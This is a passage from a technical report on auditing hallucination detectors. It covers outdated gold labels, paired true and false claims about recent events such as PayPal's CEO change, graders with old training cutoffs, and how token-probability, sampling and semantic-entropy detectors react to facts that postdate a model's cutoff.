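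A larger sample would not necessarily fix this, because deaths and the finance domain make up 93% of the records in the full dataset. The 73 test facts about finance, company officers and chemicals also lack controls, so nobody can separate the effect of newness from the difficulty of those subjects. In the domains with a second source, agreement between Wikipedia and Wikidata is weaker evidence than it looks, because volunteers often copy facts from one to the other.

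### Three ways to keep labels current

An auditor can look up each answer by hand, query a database, or have a program compute the answer when the test runs.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up by hand | Staff time at every check | Until the next check | People judge differently what is current |
| Database query | Low once the query exists | Editors' delay plus the refresh interval | Old values, and corrections that look like events |
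| Program at test time | Writing and repairing programs | Almost none | A wrong value that raises no alarm |

Hand checking is useful for claims that no database covers, but people often disagree. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), two doctoral students independently sorted 200 model responses into timely, superseded and unclear. They agreed on 76.0%, and a further round settled the other 48. The students already had the current and old answers for each item, so their disagreement was about how to read the responses. An auditor who must also find the answers could make more errors, although short claims such as "Lores is the CEO" are easier to judge than free text.

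In *PAT-Questions*, Meem, Rashid and colleagues (2024) call updating answers by hand unsustainable. Each of their 6,172 questions, such as which team a footballer currently plays for, has a Wikidata query that anyone can rerun to update the answer. They checked 1,000 answers by hand and promised to refresh the answers every quarter. They acknowledge that Wikidata can be out of date.

*Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) sampled facts that people had asked a virtual assistant about and found that Wikidata lagged behind Wikipedia by 69 days on average. If Wikidata had been that late in recording PayPal's change of chief executive, it would have listed the wrong person until 9 May. A quarterly refresh adds about six more weeks on average, so an auditor relying on it could mislabel the Lores claim for most of the spring and early summer.

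Database changes, like DynaQuest's infobox edits, may come long after the events they record. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata, from May and August 2025, and builds questions from facts that appear only in the later one. Five doctoral researchers reviewed the questions for validity and clarity, but this doesn't establish when each fact became true. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) mentions a change of Albert Einstein's country of birth from the USA to Germany, which is plainly a correction. It also tries to separate real changes from late entries with clues such as timestamps and bulk edits, since an editor who adds hundreds of values at once is probably catching up. For an audit, it is safer to require a start date in the database and then confirm it elsewhere.

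Computing the answer with a program at test time removes most of the delay but moves the work to writing the program beforehand. Zhou and colleagues estimate that writing and maintaining one such program by hand takes about four hours. When a language model wrote the code, people spent about three minutes per question, mostly on final checks. The model returned a program for 71% of the cases it attempted, and 96.3% of those programs passed review, so roughly a third of the attempts produced nothing usable.

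*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to finance and keeps better records. Each question has a fixed program that queries a professional data service every day. The program saves the answer in a dated file that nobody alters afterwards, together with the request it sent and the period the value describes. If an answer is missing or contains an error, the evaluation stops instead of using an old value. Because the data service is proprietary, outsiders can inspect the saved answers but can't freely compute new ones.

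For an audit of a few hundred claims about office holders, transfers and similar facts, checking by hand on the day of the test is probably best. At five minutes a claim, 300 claims take 25 hours. Automated checking becomes worthwhile when the facts change daily or the audit runs often.

### Disputed, revised and moving facts

Some events have no agreed label. Wikidata can store rival values side by side, which *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) calls a "plurality of facts". This suits a database, but a false positive requires a claim that is definitely true. An auditor can leave disputed claims out of the FPR and report how many there were, or attribute each claim to its source. "The electoral commission declared her the winner" may be beyond dispute even when the result of the election is not. However, the attributed version is a different claim, and a detector may accept it more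 readily.

Publishers may also revise official figures. For example, a statistics office might first report quarterly growth of 0.4% and correct it to 0.1% three months later. The claim "the economy grew by 0.4%" had a good source at first, but a detector is right to flag it after the correction. The record should keep both values with their publication dates, and the auditor should score each verdict against the value in force on the day of the verdict. Writing "the first estimate of growth was 0.4%" avoids the problem because that claim stays true after the correction.

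Figures also depend on the exact measure. Wang and colleagues describe AI agents that gave the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds as 1.247%, taken from a data aggregator, when the official value was 1.2439%. The two values match when rounded to one decimal place but not to two. An auditor should therefore specify the measure and precision in the claim. Otherwise, a detector that checks a different but reputable source will appear to produce a false positive.

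Facts can change during the test run. Wang and colleagues followed 109 financial questions from 14 to 16 September 2026, and the answers to 76 of them (70%) changed at least once. They then checked each day's answers against the next day's, allowing for rounding. The answers from the 14th were wrong for 66 of the 109 questions on the 15th, and those from the 15th were wrong for 68 on the 16th. Four answers from the 14th were wrong on the 15th but right again on the 16th, so someone who checked the labels only at the start and end of the test would have missed these changes.

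The simplest way to avoid outdated labels is to compute each label when the detector gives its verdict, as Zhou and colleagues do for their models' answers. If that isn't practical, the auditor can log the time of every verdict, check the labels before and after the run, and drop the claims whose labels changed. This works for chief executives, who rarely leave and return within a day, but prices can change and change back between the two checks, so they need a label for each verdict.

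A label may be current even when the observation behind it is old. In the same data, a Chinese deposit rate of 1.30% had an observation date of 15 January throughout, because the program found nothing newer. An auditor who dropped every label with an old observation would lose valid claims like this one.

Time zones matter mainly for facts that change daily. At eight on a Monday evening in Beijing, the New York Stock Exchange has not yet opened, so its latest closing price is Friday's. Wang and colleagues therefore use the last settled US session, which for Monday 14 September was Friday 11 September. For other claims, storing the time of the event and of each verdict in a single time zone is enough. A few hours do not affect the claim gap, since a developer that publishes a cutoff usually gives only a day or a month.

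### How many gold answers are out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how outdated five popular question sets were by 19 July 2025. For example, SelfAware, a set from 2023, still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change, and a search program looked for the current answers. The last column below multiplies the paper's two percentages.

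| Question set | Year | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated, of those | Outdated, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

An audit of recent facts selects claims that can change, so the fourth column is the relevant one. A dataset whose labels look 99% correct overall, as TriviaQA's do, can still have wrong labels for more than a third of the questions such an audit would use.

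Two of the figures in that column don't fit the rest of the paper. Jiang and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of BoolQ's changeable questions, including 17.11% where that answer contradicted the gold answer. Because BoolQ questions are yes/no, the current and gold answers must have matched on the remaining 60.67%, so at most 39.33% of the gold answers could be outdated. The Natural Questions figure looks too low. It would mean that GPT-4o-mini knew the current answer to 192 of the 193 questions whose answers had changed, but to only 103 of the 605 whose answers had not. Both figures also appear in the paper as Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the same two sets, so they may be copying errors.

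The remaining three sets range from 28% to 37%, and these figures are also rough. The search program was right on 89.5% of a sample of 105 questions, and its errors could make a correct gold answer look outdated. The program's model was also instructed to accept evidence that was not the most recent, so some of the "current" answers may have been old. Even so, an expiry rate of 10% is a modest assumption for a set of changeable facts that nobody has updated for a few years.

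### What expired labels do to the measured rate

Let *e* be the share of supposedly true claims that are no longer true. The detector flags the claims that are still true at its real FPR, and the expired ones at its detection rate on outdated claims. The audit counts all these flags as false positives, so:

measured FPR = (1 − *e*) × true FPR + *e* × detection rate on outdated claims

Suppose, with invented rates, that an evidence-based detector has a true FPR of 10% and catches 80% of outdated claims. If 10% of the labels have expired, its measured FPR is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. A closed-book detector with a true FPR of 60% that catches only 10% of outdated claims has a measured FPR of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. The same expired labels raise the better detector's measured FPR and lower the worse one's.

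| Expired labels | Evidence-based detector | Closed-book detector | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| 10% | 17% | 55% | 38 points |
| 20% | 24% | 50% | 26 points |
| 30% | 31% | 45% | 14 points |
| 40% | 38% | 40% | 2 points |

Above about 42%, the closed-book detector would appear to have the lower FPR. The error in the measured FPR equals *e* times the difference between the detection rate on outdated claims and the true FPR. Expired labels therefore raise the measured rate when the detector flags outdated claims more often than true ones, and lower it when the detector flags them less often.

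The detection rate in the formula has to match the kind of claim that expired. "Jamie Miller is the CEO of PayPal" was true for a few weeks in February 2026. The training data of a closed-book detector with a 2025 cutoff predate that, so the detector would probably flag the claim about as often as any other new claim, and the expired label would barely change the measured FPR. The 10% in the example applies to claims that the training data support, such as the one about Chriss.

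Outdated gold answers also distort the other half of the test. If an auditor collects models' answers and marks each one false when it differs from an outdated gold answer, some of the answers marked false will be true and current. If 10% of them are, the evidence-based detector's measured detection rate falls from 80% to 73%, because it correctly passes most of the current answers. The closed-book detector's rate rises from 10% to 15%, because the audit counts its flags on true, current answers as correct detections.

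Comparing two detectors fairly requires rechecking the supposedly true claims they passed as well as those they flagged. Rechecking only the flagged claims saves time, but it can understate how often a detector flags claims that are still true. With 1,000 supposedly true claims, 100 of them expired, the evidence-based detector flags 170, including 80 expired ones. Removing those 80 leaves 90 flags on 920 claims, or 9.8%, which is very close to the true rate of 10%. The closed-book detector flags 550, but only 10 of them are expired. Removing those 10 leaves 540 flags on 990 claims, or 54.5%, well below the true rate of 60%, because the 90 expired claims it passed are still counted as true.

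## From questions to test claims

Rewriting a question and its answer as a claim is simple for chief executives. "Who is the CEO of PayPal?" and "Enrique Lores" become "Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal". Other facts are harder to rewrite, and Walters and colleagues had to drop some of their own prompts because the wording was faulty. In 27 lists of statements about people who had died, the supposedly outdated line was still true after the death. One outdated finance claim read the same as its current version. Two control claims about drugs left out a qualifier that appears on the label, so a model could reasonably have rejected them.

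The text around a claim can also affect the verdict. A present-tense claim needs a date, because without one a detector may judge it as of the time of its training data. Walters and colleagues open every prompt with the date, and most of their prompts also ask for a fixed verdict line that allows "cannot verify". In a test without search, asking for that line rather than free prose lowered the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points. An auditor should therefore use the same format for every claim, preferably the one the detector will receive in use.

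### Four claims for one fact

One changed fact and one stable fact of the same kind give four claims, one for each combination of true or false and supported or unsupported by older training data.

| | Older training data support it | Older training data do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Control claim: "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Meta" | New true claim: "Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal" |
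| **False** | Outdated claim: "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" | Invented recent claim: "David Dorman is the CEO of PayPal" |

Comparing new true claims with control claims shows how much newness adds to the false positive rate. Comparing outdated claims with invented recent ones shows how much support from old data lowers the detection rate. Comparing new true claims with invented recent ones shows whether the detector can tell true claims from false ones when its training data support neither.

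The following invented rates show why an audit needs both kinds of recent claim.

| Share of claims flagged (invented rates) | Control | New true | Outdated | Invented recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that compares claims with old training data | 5% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Detector that searches the web and usually finds the answer | 5% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

Suppose the auditor tested both detectors only on control claims, which are well-known truths, and invented recent claims. Both would have an FPR of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, even though one of them flags nearly everything recent. The auditor could tell them apart only by also testing them on new true claims.

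An auditor also needs invented recent claims, because two detectors with the same FPR on recent claims can differ in how well they distinguish true claims from invented ones. Both might flag 60% of the true claims. If one flags 95% of the invented claims, it has some ability to distinguish them, and a stricter threshold for flagging could help. If the other flags 60% of the invented claims too, its verdicts on recent claims carry no information, and no threshold will change that.

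The invented claim has to be about as plausible as the true one. Lores and Dorman both sat on PayPal's board and had both run large technology companies, so old data give little reason to prefer either as chief executive. If the invented claim named a film star, the detector could reject it without knowing any news, and the audit would overstate its ability to judge recent claims. One way to check plausibility is to ask an older model which of the two claims is more likely to come true. If it picks the true claims much more than half the time, the invented ones are not plausible enough.

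Zuckerberg is too famous to be a good control. His name appears next to Meta's in a detector's training data far more often than most executives' names appear next to their companies', so an auditor should choose someone about as prominent as Lores.

### Published designs that pair claims

Walters and colleagues pair many of their facts with a true claim and a false claim. The footballer Bernardo Silva moved from Manchester City to Real Madrid in 2026, so the true claim is that he plays for Real Madrid and the false claim is that he plays for Manchester City.

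Their results show that testing only the false twins reveals little about a detector. With no search and no documents, qwen3-8b, a small open model from Alibaba, endorsed only 1 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, which would make it seem an excellent detector. But across true and outdated claims from all six subjects, only 129 of its 221 verdicts without search were right (58%). If it endorsed outdated claims as rarely in the other subjects, most of its 92 errors were rejections of true claims.

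The false twins always use the old value, so the design includes no invented recent claims. It can reveal a model's bias toward old facts over new ones, but not whether the model distinguishes real news from made-up news.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses four kinds of answer to test whether language models notice citations of replaced internet standards. For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues wrote one answer that wrongly cites the old standard, one that correctly cites its successor, and one that correctly cites the old standard for a date before the replacement. They paired each case with a fourth answer, which correctly cites an older standard that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

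In a pilot, the answers with earlier dates showed that an open model with 32 billion weights objected to almost every old citation, whatever the date. A detector audit can also use earlier dates, as in the claim "Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal in January 2026". The claim is true, but a detector that finds news of Chriss's departure and ignores the date might flag it.

Shah and colleagues count an error as caught only if the model gives the right reason, that a newer standard replaced the one cited. Recording reasons is just as useful for false positives. If a detector flags the Lores claim and explains that Chriss runs PayPal, the cause is probably old data, whereas an objection to the wording would be unrelated to recency.

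In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) ask search agents direct questions about people who have died or left office in 2026, such as whether Anne Hidalgo is currently mayor of Paris. The right answer is "no" in all four examples they print, so a system that always said "no" would get every one right. Their method for choosing indirect questions is still worth copying. They turn search off, sample several answers, and keep a question only if the model names the outdated person every time. An auditor can use the same check to confirm that a detector's model associates Chriss with PayPal. If it doesn't, the "outdated" claim may be unfamiliar to the model.

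#### A bank of ten thousand false facts

The largest collection of paired facts comes from research on training models to act on false statements. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 10,280 false facts and stored a true counterpart for each. They divided the facts evenly into four categories:

| Category | Example of a false fact |
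|---|---|
| Contradicts common knowledge | Light travels slower than sound in air |
| Subtle error | Newton's *Principia* originally stated the second law as F = ma |
| Event before the cutoff | CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012 with a mass of 122.5 GeV/c² |
| Event after the cutoff | In March 2026, CERN announced a "chrono force" that acts only on very fast particles |

An audit needs the division by cutoff, but the facts dated after the cutoff require work. A detector can flag the claim about a chrono force without any news from 2026, so that claim is a poor match for a real announcement. The true counterparts are a bigger problem because Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025 and can't have had information about events in March 2026. An auditor would have to check each counterpart before using it as a new true claim. In another of the paper's facts, a spacecraft finds in December 2026 that Jupiter's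 Great Red Spot has vanished. The paper appeared before that month, so nobody could have supplied a real event to match.

### Claims from the auditor and answers from a model

The auditor writes all four claims and knows from the gold record which are true. Many detectors are designed for different input. *Sampling-based detectors* ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of hallucination. Others use the model's internal signals. Developers often test these methods on answers that a model itself generated, as Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*.

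True answers of this kind are scarce for recent facts. Luna gets 23% right without search, so an auditor who wants 200 true answers would need to ask it about 860 questions. Those 200 answers would cover the facts that were easiest to guess.

Some answers will also be right by accident. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws amended after their cutoffs. Without sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, but none of its legal reasoning was correct. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, and the models mostly applied the old provision confidently. Grading only the outcome would therefore count justified flags as false positives, as would FreshQA's Relaxed grades.

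#### Supplying a document

The usual way around the shortage is to give the model a document that contains the new fact. An auditor could supply a recent article about PayPal, ask who runs the company, and save the answer "Enrique Lores". The detector's score for this answer then depends on whether the article is still in the prompt.

| Article during scoring | What a sampling-based detector does | What the FPR measures |
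|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Compares "Lores" with new answers from parametric knowledge, probably "Chriss" | Flags on true claims that the training data do not support |
| Kept | Compares "Lores" with new answers based on the article, probably "Lores" | Flags on true claims that the model has in front of it |

A closed-book detector should be tested without the article. Including the article tests how well the model uses evidence, and a low FPR in that condition is not evidence of a low FPR when no article is available. Walters and colleagues compared the two conditions on outdated claims about athletes. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 25 of 50 claims when given no evidence and none of the 50 when the prompt included the athlete's current Wikipedia page. For qwen3-8b, endorsements rose from 1 of 50 without the page to 8 of 49 with it, so adding a page can also make a model accept more outdated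 claims.

The method needs three checks. First, the auditor should confirm that each saved answer contains the new fact, because a model may not follow the document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted the model's own knowledge with an implausible claim than when the passage was consistent with that knowledge.

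The answer may also mention its source. Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the prompt of a model without special training. When the model went along with the fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Once the article is gone, a detector might flag an answer because a phrase such as "according to the article" no longer makes sense.

The false answers also need to be generated from articles. If true answers come from articles and false ones from a model's parametric knowledge, the two will probably differ in style, and a detector could separate them without checking any facts. An auditor can avoid this by changing a copy of the article so that it names Dorman, then generating the false answer from that copy.

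### When the grader has an old cutoff

Model-generated answers also need labels. The auditor usually gives a second language model the question, the gold answer and the generated answer, and asks whether the two answers match. This *grader*, which many papers call a judge, has its own training cutoff, so it may reject "Enrique Lores" even though the gold answer is also "Enrique Lores".

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 graders for this kind of error. They took questions from four sets, including 452 from FreshQA, and replaced each gold answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote one full-sentence answer matching the original gold answer and another matching the replacement. A grader that follows instructions should accept whichever sentence matches the gold answer it receives. (Their copy of FreshQA is dated 18 August 2025, so its maintainers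 were still updating it more than three months after the last version in the Ecosyste.ms list.)

Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as one person's name in place of another's. Others were plausible errors that GPT-5 wrote. The table shows how often each grader accepted FreshQA answers that matched the replacement. The correct figure is always 100%.

| Grader | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
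|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.2% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 100.0% |

For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference answer had been replaced with "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that this reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, so it marked the answer that matched the reference as wrong.

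The plausible replacements are more useful for an audit, because real news rarely looks as odd as a random name. Lee and colleagues found a smaller effect on FreshQA's fast-changing questions than on its never-changing ones, which is encouraging. They say the weakness persists in strong models, but GPT-5 hardly has it in their own figures, so the choice of grader matters a great deal.

Better prompts helped GPT-4o only partly. On FreshQA, replacing the gold answers at random lowered its overall grading accuracy by 32.8 percentage points. Explicitly telling the model to rely only on the supplied answer reduced the drop to 21.5 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop for plausible replacements from 8.4 points to 2.1, but increased the drop for random ones to 35.0.

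Sun and colleagues saw the same tendency when they compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human graders on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 among the humans. Fifty examples are too few to establish the size of that gap. In some of the disagreements, though, GPT-4o followed its own knowledge instead of the gold answer.

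In an audit, this error can hide false positives. Suppose a model gives 100 true answers about recent events and a detector flags 60 of them, for an FPR of 60%. The grader then labels 20 of the 100 false, which is about the rate at which GPT-4o rejects plausible replacements. If the grader and the detector have similarly outdated training data, those 20 are probably among the 60 that the detector flagged. The measured FPR is then 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the audit counts the other 20 flags as correct detections.

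### What counts as a hallucination

A grader with perfect knowledge of the news can still mislabel replies if it applies the wrong rule. Suppose the gold answer is "Enrique Lores" and the model replies "Enrique Lores, who used to run HP". Under a *faithfulness* rule, the reply is a hallucination if it adds any detail that isn't in the gold answer. Under a *factual-correctness* rule, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the gold answer or adds a false detail. The detail about HP is true, so the reply is a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule.

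Valjakka and colleagues measured the difference on 900 answers from three small open models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. A human annotator, checking outside sources where necessary, judged 499 answers true and 401 false. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and agreed closely (kappa 0.81). The table shows the paper's error counts summed across the three models.

| Source of the labels | True answers labelled false | False answers labelled true |
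|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness rule | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness rule | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness rule | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness rule | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |
| Word overlap with the gold answer | 63 (13%) | 195 (49%) |
| Strict test of whether the gold answer implies the reply | 468 (94%) | 6 (1%) |

Changing the rule cut GPT-5.4's error rate on the same true answers from 76% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.7's error rate changed much less, apparently because it applied the faithfulness prompt more leniently. A longer version of the factual-correctness prompt did not consistently improve results, so the rule seems to matter more than how fully it is explained.

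Valjakka and colleagues tested labels rather than detectors, and their questions were not about recent events. The problem could well be worse for news. A reply about a new chief executive may mention the start date, the predecessor and the reason for the change, and a gold answer that gives only the name contains none of these.

### Safeguards for the labels

The simplest safeguard is to avoid graders. Auditors already know the labels for claims they write themselves and for multiple-choice answers, which Sun and colleagues adopted for their main tests after seeing how the grader behaved. If a model has to answer freely, a program can compare short answers with a list of accepted names. The list should include variants of each name, because exact matching caused some of the false positives in the test by Yang and colleagues.

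Walters and colleagues used a program to judge whatever it could and sent the rest to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from outside the families they were testing. The model could pass an answer but not fail one, and it had to support each finding with a quotation, which a program checked against the source. People made every adverse judgement that a program couldn't settle. Walters and colleagues graded 4,108 answers by hand, and in a blind recheck of the model's passes they agreed with 181 of 194.

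Reviewing "false" labels is especially useful for recent facts, because an outdated grader errs most by rejecting true answers. With plausible replacements on FreshQA, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 20.1% of the answers that matched the supplied gold answer, but wrongly accepted only 0.7% of those that didn't. A person who checks every "false" label would therefore catch most of its mistakes. A smaller random check of the "true" labels is still worthwhile and should include control claims. Walters and colleagues found a defect in their model grader that affected only controls about living people. It didn't change their reported rates, but a similar defect in an audit could distort the comparison between new and old facts.

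The auditor should also test the grader on recent facts before using it. The grader's published cutoff is a poor substitute for this test, because *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that stated cutoffs can be unreliable and that several models have more than one partial cutoff. For each fact, the auditor gives the grader the current gold answer three times, once each with a matching reply, an outdated reply and an invented reply. The grader should accept only the matching reply. If it accepts all of 100 matching replies, its true rate of wrongly rejecting them could still be as high as 3% (one-sided 95% confidence limit), which is small enough for most audits.

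## How detectors without outside evidence react to new facts

A closed-book detector must assess the claim "Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal" using only a model's weights. The table lists six common kinds of signal and how each would probably react if the model's training data ended in mid-2025 and strongly linked Alex Chriss to PayPal.

| Signal | What the detector reads | New true claim (Lores) | Outdated claim (Chriss) |
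|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of each word in the claim | Flags | Passes |
| Agreement among samples | Repeated answers, compared with the claim | Flags | Passes |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers, compared with one another | Passes | Passes |
| The model's own estimate | Probability of the word "True" | Flags | Passes |
| Activation classifier | Numbers inside the network | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |
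| Direct verdict | The model's written judgement | Often flags | Varies by model |

Except for direct verdicts, these reactions are inferred from how each method calculates its score. A literature search found no test of sampling-based or activation-based detectors on true claims about events after the cutoff. The closest experiments test outdated answers or errors unrelated to time.

### Token probability

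A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example "Lionel Messi is a", after which a model should assign a very high probability to "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whatever the model writes is probably a guess.

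The detector takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability, which is large when the token is unexpected. For a sentence of *J* tokens, it then uses either the average or the largest value:

average = −(1/*J*) × Σ ln *p*ⱼ

maximum = the largest −ln *p*ⱼ in the sentence

Suppose the detector gives an older model the question "Who runs PayPal?" and scores the ten-token answer "Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal". The model might give "Enrique" a probability of 0.001, for a value of 6.9. If the other nine tokens have values of 0.1, the average is 0.78 and the maximum is 6.9. The same sentence about Chriss might score 0.1 on both measures. With a threshold of 1, the maximum would flag the true claim and the average would pass it. (These numbers are invented.)

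One rare word in a control claim is enough to trigger the maximum, so new claims and controls need similar wording.

Manakul and colleagues tested whether token probabilities could detect errors in 1,908 sentences from biographies that GPT-3 wrote. Annotators found that 27% of the sentences were accurate. Probability measures scored 83.2 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, compared with 73.0 for random flagging. Token probabilities therefore help detect ordinary errors, but the test included no recent claims.

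Many commercial services hide token probabilities or reveal only some of them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) received only one candidate per token from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which rules out measures that compare candidates. An operator can use probabilities from a second, open model instead, but Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA's probabilities worked noticeably worse than GPT-3's own for checking GPT-3's output. An audit of recent facts would then measure the claim gap from the second model's cutoff.

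### Agreement among repeated samples

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for models whose users can see only the output text. To check an answer, the detector asks the model the same question again, 20 times in their tests, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. The new answers should repeat the fact if the model learned it well, but many should contradict the first answer if it was a guess.

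One version passes each new answer, together with the claim, to a small *natural language inference* model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. The claim's score is the average probability of a contradiction over *N* answers:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ P(answer *n* contradicts the claim)

If ten new answers all name Chriss, the claim naming Lores scores close to 1 and the claim naming Chriss scores close to 0, so the detector flags the true claim and passes the outdated one.

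A less certain model might name Chriss in six of ten answers, Jamie Miller in two and Lores in two, since Lores already chaired PayPal's board in 2025. The true Lores claim then scores 0.8 and the false Chriss claim 0.4, so any threshold that flags the Chriss claim also flags the Lores claim.

#### When the model answers "I don't know"

A model may also reply that it doesn't know who runs PayPal now. Another version of SelfCheckGPT prompts a language model to judge whether each new answer supports the claim, and counts "no" as 1. A refusal doesn't support any claim, so ten refusals would give any claim about PayPal's chief executive a score of 1, whether or not it is true. A model that refuses to answer questions about events after its cutoff could therefore raise this detector's FPR.

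Expressions of doubt trigger other detectors too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. The study is about wrong answers, so it gives no FPR, but it suggests that auditors should count refusals among the samples before blaming a high FPR on outdated facts.

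#### When the checking model knows less than the author

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much a gap in knowledge can raise the FPR. One of their baselines was cross-examination, in which one model questions another about a passage and flags the passage if the answers contradict it. ChatGPT wrote all the passages. The researchers first had ChatGPT answer the questions, then repeated the test with Llama-2-7B, a smaller open model. The counts below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

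| Model answering the questions | False passages flagged | True passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 12 of 78 (15%) | 4 of 222 (2%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 77 of 78 (99%) | 216 of 222 (97%) |

Yang and colleagues attribute the change to knowledge gaps between the two models. A claim from after the cutoff creates a similar gap because it contains a fact the checking model lacks. But Llama-2-7B was also the weaker model, and the passages were not about news, so 97% is not an estimate of the FPR on recent claims.

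In the same tests, a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures the similarity of texts flagged 216 of the 222 true passages, even when ChatGPT checked its own work. Yang and colleagues had set the detector's threshold using passages by GPT-3, and it didn't work on ChatGPT's passages.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also ask the model the same question repeatedly, usually ten times. They compare the answers only with one another. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Alex Chriss" and "PayPal's CEO is Alex Chriss" count as one meaning. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, then:

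semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, when ten answers all differ in meaning. The unit is the *nat* because the formula uses natural logarithms.

For the PayPal question, six answers naming Chriss, two naming Miller and two naming Lores give:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322 ≈ 0.95 nats

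If all ten answers name Chriss, the only cluster has a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0 the entropy is 0.

Published versions differ in details that affect the threshold. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, use logarithms to base 2, which turns 0.95 nats into 1.37 bits. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes a version that sums the probabilities of the answers in each cluster instead of counting the answers. If those probabilities are scaled to total 1, ten answers with one meaning still give 0.

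#### A score for the question

The formula measures how much the model's answers to a question vary and does not use the claim being checked, so "Lores" and "Chriss" receive the same score. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the detector would flag both claims when the answers split 6, 2 and 2, and pass both when the answers all name Chriss. In the unanimous case, a consistency check would wrongly flag "Lores", the true new claim.

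*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to a given claim by sorting the answers by whether they imply the claim, contradict it or do neither. The table compares the three scores, assuming the software classifies every pair of names correctly.

| Score | Lores, answers split 6/2/2 | Chriss, answers split 6/2/2 | Lores, all answers "Chriss" | Chriss, all answers "Chriss" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
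| Consistency check (0 to 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of agreement with the claim (nats) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The adapted score still indicates certainty when every answer contradicts the claim. Ten answers that all contradict the Lores claim form one cluster, so the entropy is 0.

Farquhar and colleagues' own method for longer texts, by contrast, turns each factual claim into several questions, generates three new answers to each, and clusters them with the original claim as a fourth answer. If all three new answers name Chriss, the Lores claim forms a second cluster and the entropy is 0.56 nats. The Chriss claim joins the existing cluster, so its entropy is 0. An auditor therefore has to check whether a "semantic entropy" detector includes the claim among the answers it clusters, because this can determine whether it flags a true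 new claim.

#### Replaced facts and new events

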